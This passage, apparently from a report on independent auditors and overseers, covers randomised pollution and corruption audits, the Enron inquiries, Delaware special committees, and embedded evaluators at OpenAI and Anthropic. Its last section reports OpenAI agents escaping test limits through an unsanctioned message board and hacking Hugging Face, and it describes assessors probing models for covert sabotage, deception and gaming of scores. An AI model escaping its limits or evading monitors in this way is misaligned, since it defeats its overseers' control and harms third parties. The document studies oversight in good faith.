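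About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no audit. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the difference was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, and plants that discharged their waste water without further treatment elsewhere averaged 191.

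The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them remained over it. The board's penalties help explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% where the reading was over ten times the limit.

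The evidence that pollution fell is stronger than the estimate of how much it fell. A few control plants had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers thought the high readings were genuine because those plants had records of violations. They tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

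In January 2015 the board adopted random assignment and re-checks for its environmental audits, according to 3ie, a research funder that had supported the experiment.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

Because plants received the four parts as a package, the lottery cannot show what each contributed, but the timing gives some clues. Auditors in the reformed group reported higher pollution from the first season, before the accuracy bonus existed, so the other three parts must have had some effect without it. Their readings then declined over the year, probably because plants were cleaning up. When the bonus began, their readings jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, while the control group's stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest still, though something else could have changed at the same time.

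The evidence that re-checks had a separate effect is weaker. Auditors working at control plants became more accurate after the researchers re-checked one of their clients, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

Raising the fee would probably have achieved little without the other changes, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Duflo and colleagues argue that the other parts also depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, the threat of re-checks would have to outweigh the business an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency. The old fee would not have paid for the samples, even if the researchers had assigned the auditors.

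An Italian reform, though not a field experiment, gives more evidence on the choice of auditor. Local politicians used to choose their towns' auditors, until a national reform introduced a random draw. The reform reached towns at different times, so they can be compared. Vannutelli, in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the draw broke the connections between auditors and mayors. The towns' finances improved, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*.

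*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* describes a laboratory experiment that varies whether a supplier chooses the auditor of its working practices, pays the auditor, or does both.

In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market besides Gujarat's in which someone other than the audited party hired the auditor. After Enron collapsed, the United States placed company auditors under a new oversight body, but it did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the securities regulator had recommended this.

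### Village roads in Indonesia

Gujarat's auditors wanted to please the plants that hired them. Government auditors don't have that problem, but officials may ignore them if they rarely visit or cannot punish anyone. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested whether the prospect of a government audit would reduce theft in 608 villages on Java, Indonesia. Each village was about to surface a dirt road as part of a project that cost about $8,900 on average. An elected local team bought the sand, rocks and gravel and hired the workers.

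A village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit. Officials in a randomly chosen group of villages learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

To measure theft, engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road and estimated how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost in honest construction, then compared the estimated true cost of each road with the village's accounts.

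Officials could not account for about 28% of spending in villages with the usual chance of an audit. Making an audit certain reduced that share by about 8 percentage points, or nearly a third. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that auditors had also visited during construction did no better than the rest. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

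About a fifth of the money went missing even when an audit was certain. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were breaches of procedure, such as improper tendering (38%) or too few receipts (17%), which could not prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that missing spending in those villages fell to about 6%.

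Officials may also have shifted their favours to hiring, which the auditors did not examine. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. Only about 30% of households had such work. Olken suspects that jobs for relatives partly replaced theft, but officials may have hired family members because they trusted them to work well.

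The audits were probably still worth the money. Olken estimates a net benefit of about $245 per village, even after counting the officials' lost takings as a cost.

Olken also tested an approach closer to the fire alarms that McCubbins and Schwartz describe. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where the project team explained its spending, and others received anonymous comment forms as well. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but overall missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points in either group, too little to distinguish from chance. The invitations reduced theft of wages but not of materials, which made up most of the cost. Workers have a strong reason to complain when they are cheated of pay, but each villager loses only a little when the project skimps on gravel.

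Comment forms worked better when schools handed them out than when neighbourhood heads did. When the heads distributed them, the replies were more favourable and missing spending did not fall, probably because the heads gave the forms to people who already supported the project. The people under scrutiny could bias the feedback by choosing who received the forms, without altering any of them.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that the invitations and comment forms did substantially reduce missing spending in villages where an audit was not certain. The effect disappeared in audited villages. They argue that people watch officials less when they can leave the job to an effective auditor. If so, a principal that adds an auditor may lose some of the information it used to get from complaints.

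### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government started choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It published the findings and sent them to the media, so some voters learned about their mayor's conduct before the 2004 local elections and others only afterwards.

*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan 2007) used this difference in timing to compare municipalities with the same level of reported corruption. The sample covered 373 municipalities, according to J-PAL's *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil*. Audits before the election reduced the incumbent mayor's chance of re-election by about 20%, and the effect was larger in places with a local radio station. Publishing the audits was therefore not enough to inform many voters, who needed someone to report the findings to them.

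The lottery drew some municipalities more than once, producing 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) used these repeat audits in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* to test whether an audit changed later conduct. They found that a past audit reduced future corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. In their model, most of the reduction came from greater fear of consequences other than losing an election. Voters punished mayors, but the risk of legal action seems to have done more to prevent corruption.

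The 8% fall in Brazil is much smaller than the fall of nearly a third in Java, but the two studies made different comparisons. Olken compared officials who expected to be audited for certain with officials who had a 4% chance of an audit. In Brazil, all the municipalities compared were subject to the lottery, so the 8% measures only the further effect of having already been audited and leaves out any deterrence that the lottery produced in all of them.

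### Why more inspections changed little

During the auditor experiment in Gujarat, the same researchers and the pollution board also doubled the rate at which the board's own staff inspected some plants, choosing the extra inspections at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that compliance rose only slightly.

They attribute this weak result mainly to poor targeting. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they concentrated on those they expected to be dirty. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest might receive ten. The random inspections found fewer of the extreme violators for whom the board reserved its harshest penalties. In the researchers' simulations, inspections that the board targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Even so, the board knew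 little about what plants emitted, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Assigning auditors at random helped in the auditor experiment because plants could no longer pick lenient ones, and the worst polluters were still supposed to be audited. In the inspection experiment, plants were chosen at random for extra attention, so inspectors went to many where they had little to find. Together, the results suggest that a principal should stop the overseen body from choosing its examiner but let the examiner decide where to look, as the Mexico Declaration also recommends.

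The same discretion that lets an examiner pursue the worst offenders also lets the examiner spare friends. Brazil's lottery made it harder for federal politicians to aim audits at their opponents. A principal worried about both problems could leave most examinations to the examiner's judgement and draw the rest at random. The random examinations would also show how much the examiner missed when choosing whom to examine.

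### From readings to judgements

The researchers in Gujarat and Java could measure the same thing twice. If an auditor and an engineering college sample one chimney ten days apart and get very different results, somebody has probably made a mistake or lied. A principal often wants to know something less definite, such as whether managers misled their board or ignored a serious risk. Two careful, honest reviewers may disagree about that. If the principal pays reviewers for agreeing with each other, each may report what they expect the other to say.

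Credit ratings give some evidence that payment distorts judgements too. Companies that issue bonds often pay for their own ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more commercial team that issued the ratings. Neither study was an experiment, but both concern opinions about the future, which can't be checked by repeating a physical measurement.

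Reviewers may also come to favour a client without intending to deceive anyone. A July 2025 paper in *Science* by Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles examined the auditors who assess whether the claims of carbon offset projects are credible. Offsets are credits for reducing emissions elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that Coglianese and Giles blame both financial incentives and unconscious bias towards the client for these auditors' failures. A penalty for lying does little about unconscious bias, because the reviewer believes the favourable finding. Stopping the client from choosing and paying the reviewer may matter more for judgements of this kind.

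Random assignment may also need changes in complex organisations. A new financial auditor has to learn the client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that an assignment might last longer than a year. Longer assignments let auditors build skill but raise the risk that clients will capture them.

Another option is to break a judgement into checkable facts. A reviewer can establish whether the board received a test result before a vote, even if the reviewer can't prove that managers meant to mislead it. Olken's auditors rarely found proof of theft, but villages that scored better on their paperwork checks had less missing money. Relying only on such checks is risky because officials may shift their misconduct to whatever the reviewer doesn't count, as the jobs for relatives show.

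A principal can also test the reviewer with a case whose answer it already knows. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by David Rahman in which the principal changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. The owners of the block of flats could send a surveyor to a roof with a defect they had already confirmed. This would work for judgements as well as measurements if the surveyor could not tell the test from an ordinary job. It would show whether the surveyor notices and reports that kind of defect, but a surveyor who reports a cracked tile might still keep quiet about a fault that would lose the management company its contract.

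## Independent counsel and advisers for company boards

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and approves the largest deals on behalf of the shareholders. In big listed companies, most directors are outsiders with careers elsewhere who meet only a few times a year. The accountants, lawyers and risk officers who could contradict what managers tell the board usually work for those managers. The board can hire its own advisers, but it usually does so only when a deal involves an obvious conflict of interest or something has already gone wrong.

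The board of Enron, a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, was experienced but had this problem. In 1999 the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, got the board's permission to run two investment partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that would do business with Enron. The directors knew that Fastow could profit if Enron got a bad price. They required the chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer to approve every LJM2 deal, and the board's audit committee to review the deals once a year.

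These controls still depended on Fastow's colleagues. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) found in *Report of Investigation* that the committee reviews reportedly took ten to fifteen minutes and did not cover the terms of the deals. Their chapter on the board, which the law professors Baird and Picker (2002) reprint in *Governance/Andersen*, describes what managers held back. The list of deals for 1999 omitted two of the ten. In May 2000 Fastow told directors that LJM2 expected a return of about 18% on its investments, but in October he showed his own investors a projection of 51%. Later deals may explain some of the increase, but he apparently never corrected the figure he gave the board. Directors expected him to earn modest sums for what he described as three hours' work a week, but he made at least $30 million.

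The directors also missed warnings they did receive. When they approved the first of four financial vehicles called Raptors, managers gave them a list of risks that began with "accounting scrutiny". A Raptor was supposed to protect Enron against losses on its investments, but it relied on Enron's own shares to pay, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. The directors were reassured by the approval of Arthur Andersen, the company's auditor, which had also earned $5.7 million advising on the partnerships' deals.

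A special committee is meant to give a board its own source of information. A few directors with no stake in the matter under review hire their own lawyers and, if they must judge a price, their own investment bank. The lawyers can question staff and read documents without going through the managers involved, and the bank can make its own valuation. If a deal involves a conflict of interest, the committee should also be able to negotiate the terms and reject the deal.

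### Two inquiries at Enron

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an accountant who worked for Fastow, wrote to Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". The Los Angeles Times' *Vinson & Elkins’ Turn in the Enron Spotlight* reports that she advised him not to have Enron's longstanding law firm, Vinson & Elkins (V&E), investigate, because it had given legal opinions on some of the deals. Lay and the general counsel, James Derrick, chose V&E anyway. According to AccessWDUN, a Georgia news site, Derrick was a former partner there. He and Lay saw the drawback but thought a firm that knew the deals would work faster, and they wanted only a preliminary inquiry.

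V&E reported to Derrick in a letter of 15 October, which Baird and Picker (2002) include in *Understanding Enron's Transactions II*. The firm had agreed with him not to second-guess Andersen's accounting, analyse every transaction or interview anyone who had left Enron. V&E concluded that the deals had "bad cosmetics" and could lead to lawsuits, but that the facts did not justify a wider investigation by independent lawyers and auditors.

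The next day Enron announced a $544 million charge against earnings and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity, both connected with LJM2. On 28 October the board set up a special committee. Its chairman, law school dean William Powers, had joined the board that month solely to investigate the partnerships, according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record. The committee hired another law firm, Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, and accountants to advise it.

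| | V&E review | Powers committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the lawyers | Chairman and general counsel | Special committee of the board |
| Lawyers' earlier role | Advised on many of the deals and how to disclose them | Newly hired for the inquiry |
| Question | Did Watkins raise new facts that called for a wider inquiry? | What were the deals, what went wrong and who was responsible? |
| Accounting | Accepted Andersen's view | Took separate accounting advice |
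| Main gaps in access | No former staff and nobody outside Enron except Andersen | No subpoena power; Fastow and others mostly refused interviews; few Andersen papers |
| Time taken | About seven weeks | About three months |
| Conclusion | No wider inquiry needed | Earnings overstated by almost $1 billion in just over a year, and failures by managers, directors, lawyers and auditors |
| Form | Letter to the general counsel | Public report of about 200 pages |

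Both inquiries looked at the forms that managers had to complete for each LJM deal. V&E found that the company had generally followed its procedures. Powers and colleagues found that the forms came with the compliance boxes already ticked, that some lacked signatures and that some deals had closed before anyone completed the form. V&E also listed as a safeguard that Enron's negotiators did not report to Fastow, but Powers and colleagues identified at least 13 deals in which they did.

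V&E also asked Fastow about a rumour that he had a secret agreement protecting LJM from losses. He denied it, and V&E found no solid basis for the allegation. Fastow later pleaded guilty to fraud and testified in 2006 that he had received such assurances.

Max Hendrick, the V&E partner who signed the letter, defended the review at the same trial. Graczyk reports in *Outside law firm probed complaints* that Hendrick testified that many of Watkins's concerns came from office gossip and footnotes in financial reports. Watkins had told V&E that she had no first-hand knowledge of the secret agreement. The Powers committee thought she had some facts wrong but was right about several of the most important problems. It described V&E's result as "largely predetermined" by the inquiry's scope and process.

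The contrast doesn't isolate the effect of hiring independent lawyers. The Powers committee started after Enron had admitted to large losses, when denial had become harder, and it had a much broader task. The difference in scope probably mattered most, since no law firm could have found the accounting errors without questioning the accounting. But a firm with no earlier work at Enron to protect would have had less reason to accept limits on the inquiry's scope. Even a good inquiry that August would have come too late to prevent most of the damage, because Enron had already completed all the Raptor deals and only had to wind them up.

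The Powers committee had conflicts too. Herbert Winokur had been on the board when it approved the deals, so he took no part in judging the directors. Powers's law school had ties to V&E, so he left the other two members to assess the firm. The report states who wrote which parts, so readers could allow for these conflicts. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had no such ties and far more power. It issued more than 50 subpoenas, and its staff went through over 350 boxes of documents. Its July 2002 report was harsher on the directors, concluding that they had knowingly allowed high-risk accounting.

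### Rules on who advises the board

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, largely in response to Enron and the accounting fraud at WorldCom. Section 301 of the act sets rules for the audit committees of companies listed on American stock exchanges. Members may not take consulting fees from the company. The committee, not management, appoints the outside auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. The committee must also give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting. It may hire independent counsel and other advisers when it thinks it needs them, and the company must provide whatever funding the committee considers appropriate.

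Managers can therefore no longer deny an audit committee advice by refusing to pay for it. But section 301 does not require the committee to hire anyone. V&E briefed Enron's audit committee in early October 2001, and the committee could have asked for a second firm then. Section 301 also applies only to audit committees. The main rules for special committees that negotiate deals come from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated.

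Delaware judges usually defer to a board's business decisions. They examine a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder much more closely, because that shareholder can often decide who stays on the board. The controlling shareholder traditionally had to prove that such a deal was entirely fair, but if an independent committee had negotiated it, the challengers had to prove that it was unfair.

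*Kahn v. Tremont* (1997) made this shift in the burden of proof depend partly on the committee's advisers. Harold Simmons controlled both Tremont and a company called Valhi, which sold Tremont a block of shares in a third Simmons company for about $90 million. Tremont formed a committee of three outside directors. The committee's bank had earned substantial fees from Simmons's companies, and its lawyer, whom Tremont's general counsel had recommended, had done work connected with those companies. Two of the directors left most of the work to the third, a former paid consultant to Simmons's companies. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the committee had not acted independently. It sent the case back to the lower court, where Simmons's side would have to prove that the price was fair.

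Well-qualified advisers are not enough if the committee doesn't use their findings, as *In re Southern Peru* (2011) showed. Grupo México controlled Southern Peru, a listed copper producer, and wanted it to buy Minera México, a private mining company that Grupo México also owned. The price was about $3.1 billion in Southern Peru shares. Southern Peru's special committee hired Goldman Sachs, whose early analysis valued Minera at around $1.7 billion.

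The committee moved to a relative valuation instead of demanding a much lower price. Goldman applied similar methods to both companies, which made Southern Peru's shares seem worth less than their market price and the exchange look fairer. In a simplified version, a buyer who is about to pay $3.1 billion in shares for a $1.7 billion mine decides that the shares are worth only $1.7 billion. But investors are willing to pay $3.1 billion for those shares, so the buyer is still giving up $3.1 billion.

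The committee spent about eight months on the deal and accepted terms close to the original request. The value of the shares rose to about $3.7 billion before the deal closed, but the committee did not ask for a new analysis. The judge, Leo Strine, thought the committee's members were competent and its advisers were among the best available. But the board had asked the committee only to evaluate the deal, and the committee's members behaved as if they had to find a way to accept it. One of them also worked for a shareholder that wanted Grupo México's cooperation in selling its stake. Strine ordered Grupo México's side to pay about $1.35 billion, or roughly $2 billion with interest, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the award in 2012.

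### What SB 21 changed

By 2024 Delaware's courts had become more demanding. *In re Match Group* held that a company wanting judges to defer to its deal with a controlling shareholder needed approval from both the other shareholders and a committee whose members were all independent. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes Senate Bill 21 as a response to decisions like this one. Delaware's legislature passed the bill in March 2025, when companies were considering moving to other states.

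SB 21 gives a company a "safe harbour" for most deals with a controlling shareholder if either an independent committee or the disinterested shareholders approve. A deal that takes the company private still needs both approvals. The committee must have at least two members, know the material facts, and have authority from the board to negotiate and reject the deal. A majority of its disinterested members must approve in good faith and without gross negligence. If the deal meets these conditions, a court can neither block it nor award damages, as Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) explains.

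A shareholder of Clearway Energy challenged SB 21 after the company bought assets for $117 million in a deal with its controlling shareholder. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, he argued that the legislature had unlawfully limited the courts' powers and wiped out existing claims, because the law also covers earlier deals unless a case was under way by 17 February 2025. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected his challenge in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on 27 February 2026. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to use an informed committee of disinterested directors, a vote of disinterested minority shareholders, or both.

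A committee's approval now matters more, because it can end a case that a court would previously have examined for fairness. Southern Peru's committee would not have qualified, since the board had asked it only to evaluate the deal. A board can solve that by passing a resolution that lets the committee negotiate and refuse a deal, but the committee may still be reluctant to use that power.

The safe harbour does not set a separate test for the independence of the committee's advisers. A shareholder could argue that hiring a bank with ties to the controlling shareholder was grossly negligent, or that the committee did not know about those ties. Courts have not yet settled when such arguments succeed. SB 21 makes the rules more predictable, and it may spare companies lawsuits over reasonable deals. But under it, fewer cases will reach a trial like *Southern Peru*, through which outsiders learned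 what that committee's bank had told it.

### Do outside directors help?

Companies choose their own directors, so a simple comparison of boards cannot show whether outside directors improve performance. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), by Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, avoids this problem by using the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the accompanying stock exchange rules, which forced some companies to add outside directors. The paper judges how hard it was to learn about a company by the number of financial analysts who followed it, how much their forecasts disagreed and how wrong the forecasts were.

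Performance improved after outsiders joined the boards of companies that were easy to understand, and worsened at those that were hard to understand. The analysts' record is an indirect measure of how hard a company is for directors to understand, since directors can see things analysts cannot. Still, the result suggests that independent directors help only when they can learn enough about the company, and that replacing insiders with outsiders may remove knowledge the board needed.

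Managers may also tell an independent board less. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira model a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. Information from the chief executive improves the board's advice but also makes it easier for the board to interfere. Suppose good advice on a project is worth 10 to the chief executive, who would lose 30 if the board cancelled the project. If a tough board that learns the facts has a 50% chance of cancelling, the expected loss is 15, so the chief executive withholds them. With a friendly board, the chance is 20% and the expected loss is only 6, so the chief executive shares the facts to get advice. Shareholders can therefore sometimes do better with a less independent board.

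This reasoning is weaker if the board has its own source of information. In the same example, suppose the tough board has an 80% chance of finding out by itself. The chief executive then expects to lose 12 by keeping quiet. Telling the board means losing 15 but gaining advice worth 10, a net loss of 5, so the chief executive does better by telling it. A source that rarely found anything would not have this effect.

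In a 2014 empirical reply, Christopher Armstrong, John Core and Wayne Guay used the same kind of rule change as Duchin and colleagues and found that companies forced to add independent directors became more transparent to investors. This is evidence against the idea that independent boards generally make managers more secretive, but it mostly concerns what companies told the market. Managers could publish more and still keep awkward facts from the board. At Enron, managers withheld information from a board that had been very accommodating.

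### The WilmerHale review of OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Altman returned within days, after pressure from employees and investors, and all but one of the directors lost their seats, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*. In the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, the journalist says that directors who had fired Altman demanded an outside investigation as a condition of leaving.

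They did not choose the investigator. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board when Altman returned, formed a committee, interviewed several law firms and picked WilmerHale (OpenAI, 2023). WilmerHale is the successor to the firm that advised the Powers committee. Nobody had accused Taylor or Summers of anything, and neither had taken part in the dismissal. But a damaging finding about Altman would have reopened the settlement that had put them on the board.

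OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's review on 8 March 2024. The firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. It found that the old board had acted within its powers and had described its reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the removal to "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" rather than worries about product safety, the pace of development or finances. It also criticised the directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns.

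The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. It also set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and tightened its policy on conflicts of interest.

The summary did not explain what had destroyed the trust, as Gerut (2024) noted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. That day, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, hinted at the cause in a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). They said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

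More details came out in spring 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the Piedmont Exedra. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Toner said she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her a model called GPT-4 Turbo did not need review by the company's safety board, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

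This testimony is compatible with the published finding on product safety, because directors can believe a product is safe and still object if they cannot trust the chief executive's account of how the company checked it. But a reader of the summary would not have guessed that safety reviews were part of the dispute. Toner and McCauley had an interest in defending their decision, and the court did not settle who was right about Altman's candour. Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, and the judge dismissed his claims after an advisory jury found against him, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports.

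Farrow says WilmerHale delivered its findings only in oral briefings, and that many legal experts he spoke to thought this extraordinary. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to avoid a written report, which opponents may obtain and quote in court, but directors who join later then have no written findings to read. Altman told Farrow and his co-author, Andrew Marantz, that he believed every director who joined after his return had received the briefings. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called that "an absolute, outright lie", according to passages from their New Yorker article that the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Some board members told the journalists that doubts about the review might make another investigation necessary.

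## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

OpenAI's board hired WilmerHale to review a dispute that was already over. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began letting embedded evaluators examine their work in progress. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Previously, outside testers mostly saw a finished model shortly before its release.

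In July 2026, several of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from a House of Commons committee chair to the minister for AI. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which an outsider who has only the model cannot check.

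In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together and to admit embedded evaluators who would verify that the companies kept their commitments. He promised that Anthropic would admit evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

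### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. The Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) adds that they can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

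Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require narrow redactions. This gives METR more independence than it had in an exercise earlier in 2026, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which four companies received private reports and approved what non-public information METR could disclose. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

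METR published its first report from inside Anthropic on 5 November. Its staff had worked there from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

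METR said it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of model capabilities, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

Comparing the public and private versions of an Anthropic risk report gives better evidence of what an outside reader can add. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR also read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"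 would have been more informative, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public statement was defensible, but readers with only that version could not have known how close the estimate was to two. METR needed the private report to learn this, but did not need to work inside Anthropic.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz quotes the tasks OpenAI set for three of them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the fourth.

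| Assessor | Agreed task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures its monitors missed |
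| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of the scoring |

Each assessor publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. Apollo considers its right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential condition.

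Conversations with employees carry a further restriction. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish information from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that somebody switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can report this after finding the gap in the logs. Without access to those logs, it needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against publishing gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over which employee claims about the company Apollo can publish.

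Transluce says its access is not like an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models, so the public won't learn what it finds about the models that Apollo thinks outsiders most need to examine.

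The table puts the six questions to METR's arrangement at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What can it see? | Nearly what the company's own risk team can | A handful of models, including their written reasoning, and selected tests and records |
| Who appoints and removes it? | Anthropic invited METR and can withdraw the access | OpenAI invited Transluce and approves each staff member |
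| Who pays? | Donors, though Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs |
| Who decides what it publishes? | METR, subject to redactions | Transluce, subject to redactions and the ban on internal-only models |
| Has it the skill? | Specialists, but few for the size of the company | Specialists, for six weeks |
| Does the principal use it? | Too early to tell | Too early to tell, but a board committee will receive the full findings |

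Mowshowitz considers the four assessors good choices but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but reporting impartially on a possible buyer is still awkward.

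### Free of fees but not of favours

Gujarat's pollution auditors needed fees from the plants they inspected. Donors fund METR instead, and its *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. But donor funding doesn't remove the pressure to be lenient, because METR still needs access to the companies, and a company offended by one evaluator may invite a gentler one next time.

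Familiarity between evaluators and company staff is a further concern. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR has a conflict of interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove, but readers can't know from a disclosure how much to discount a report.

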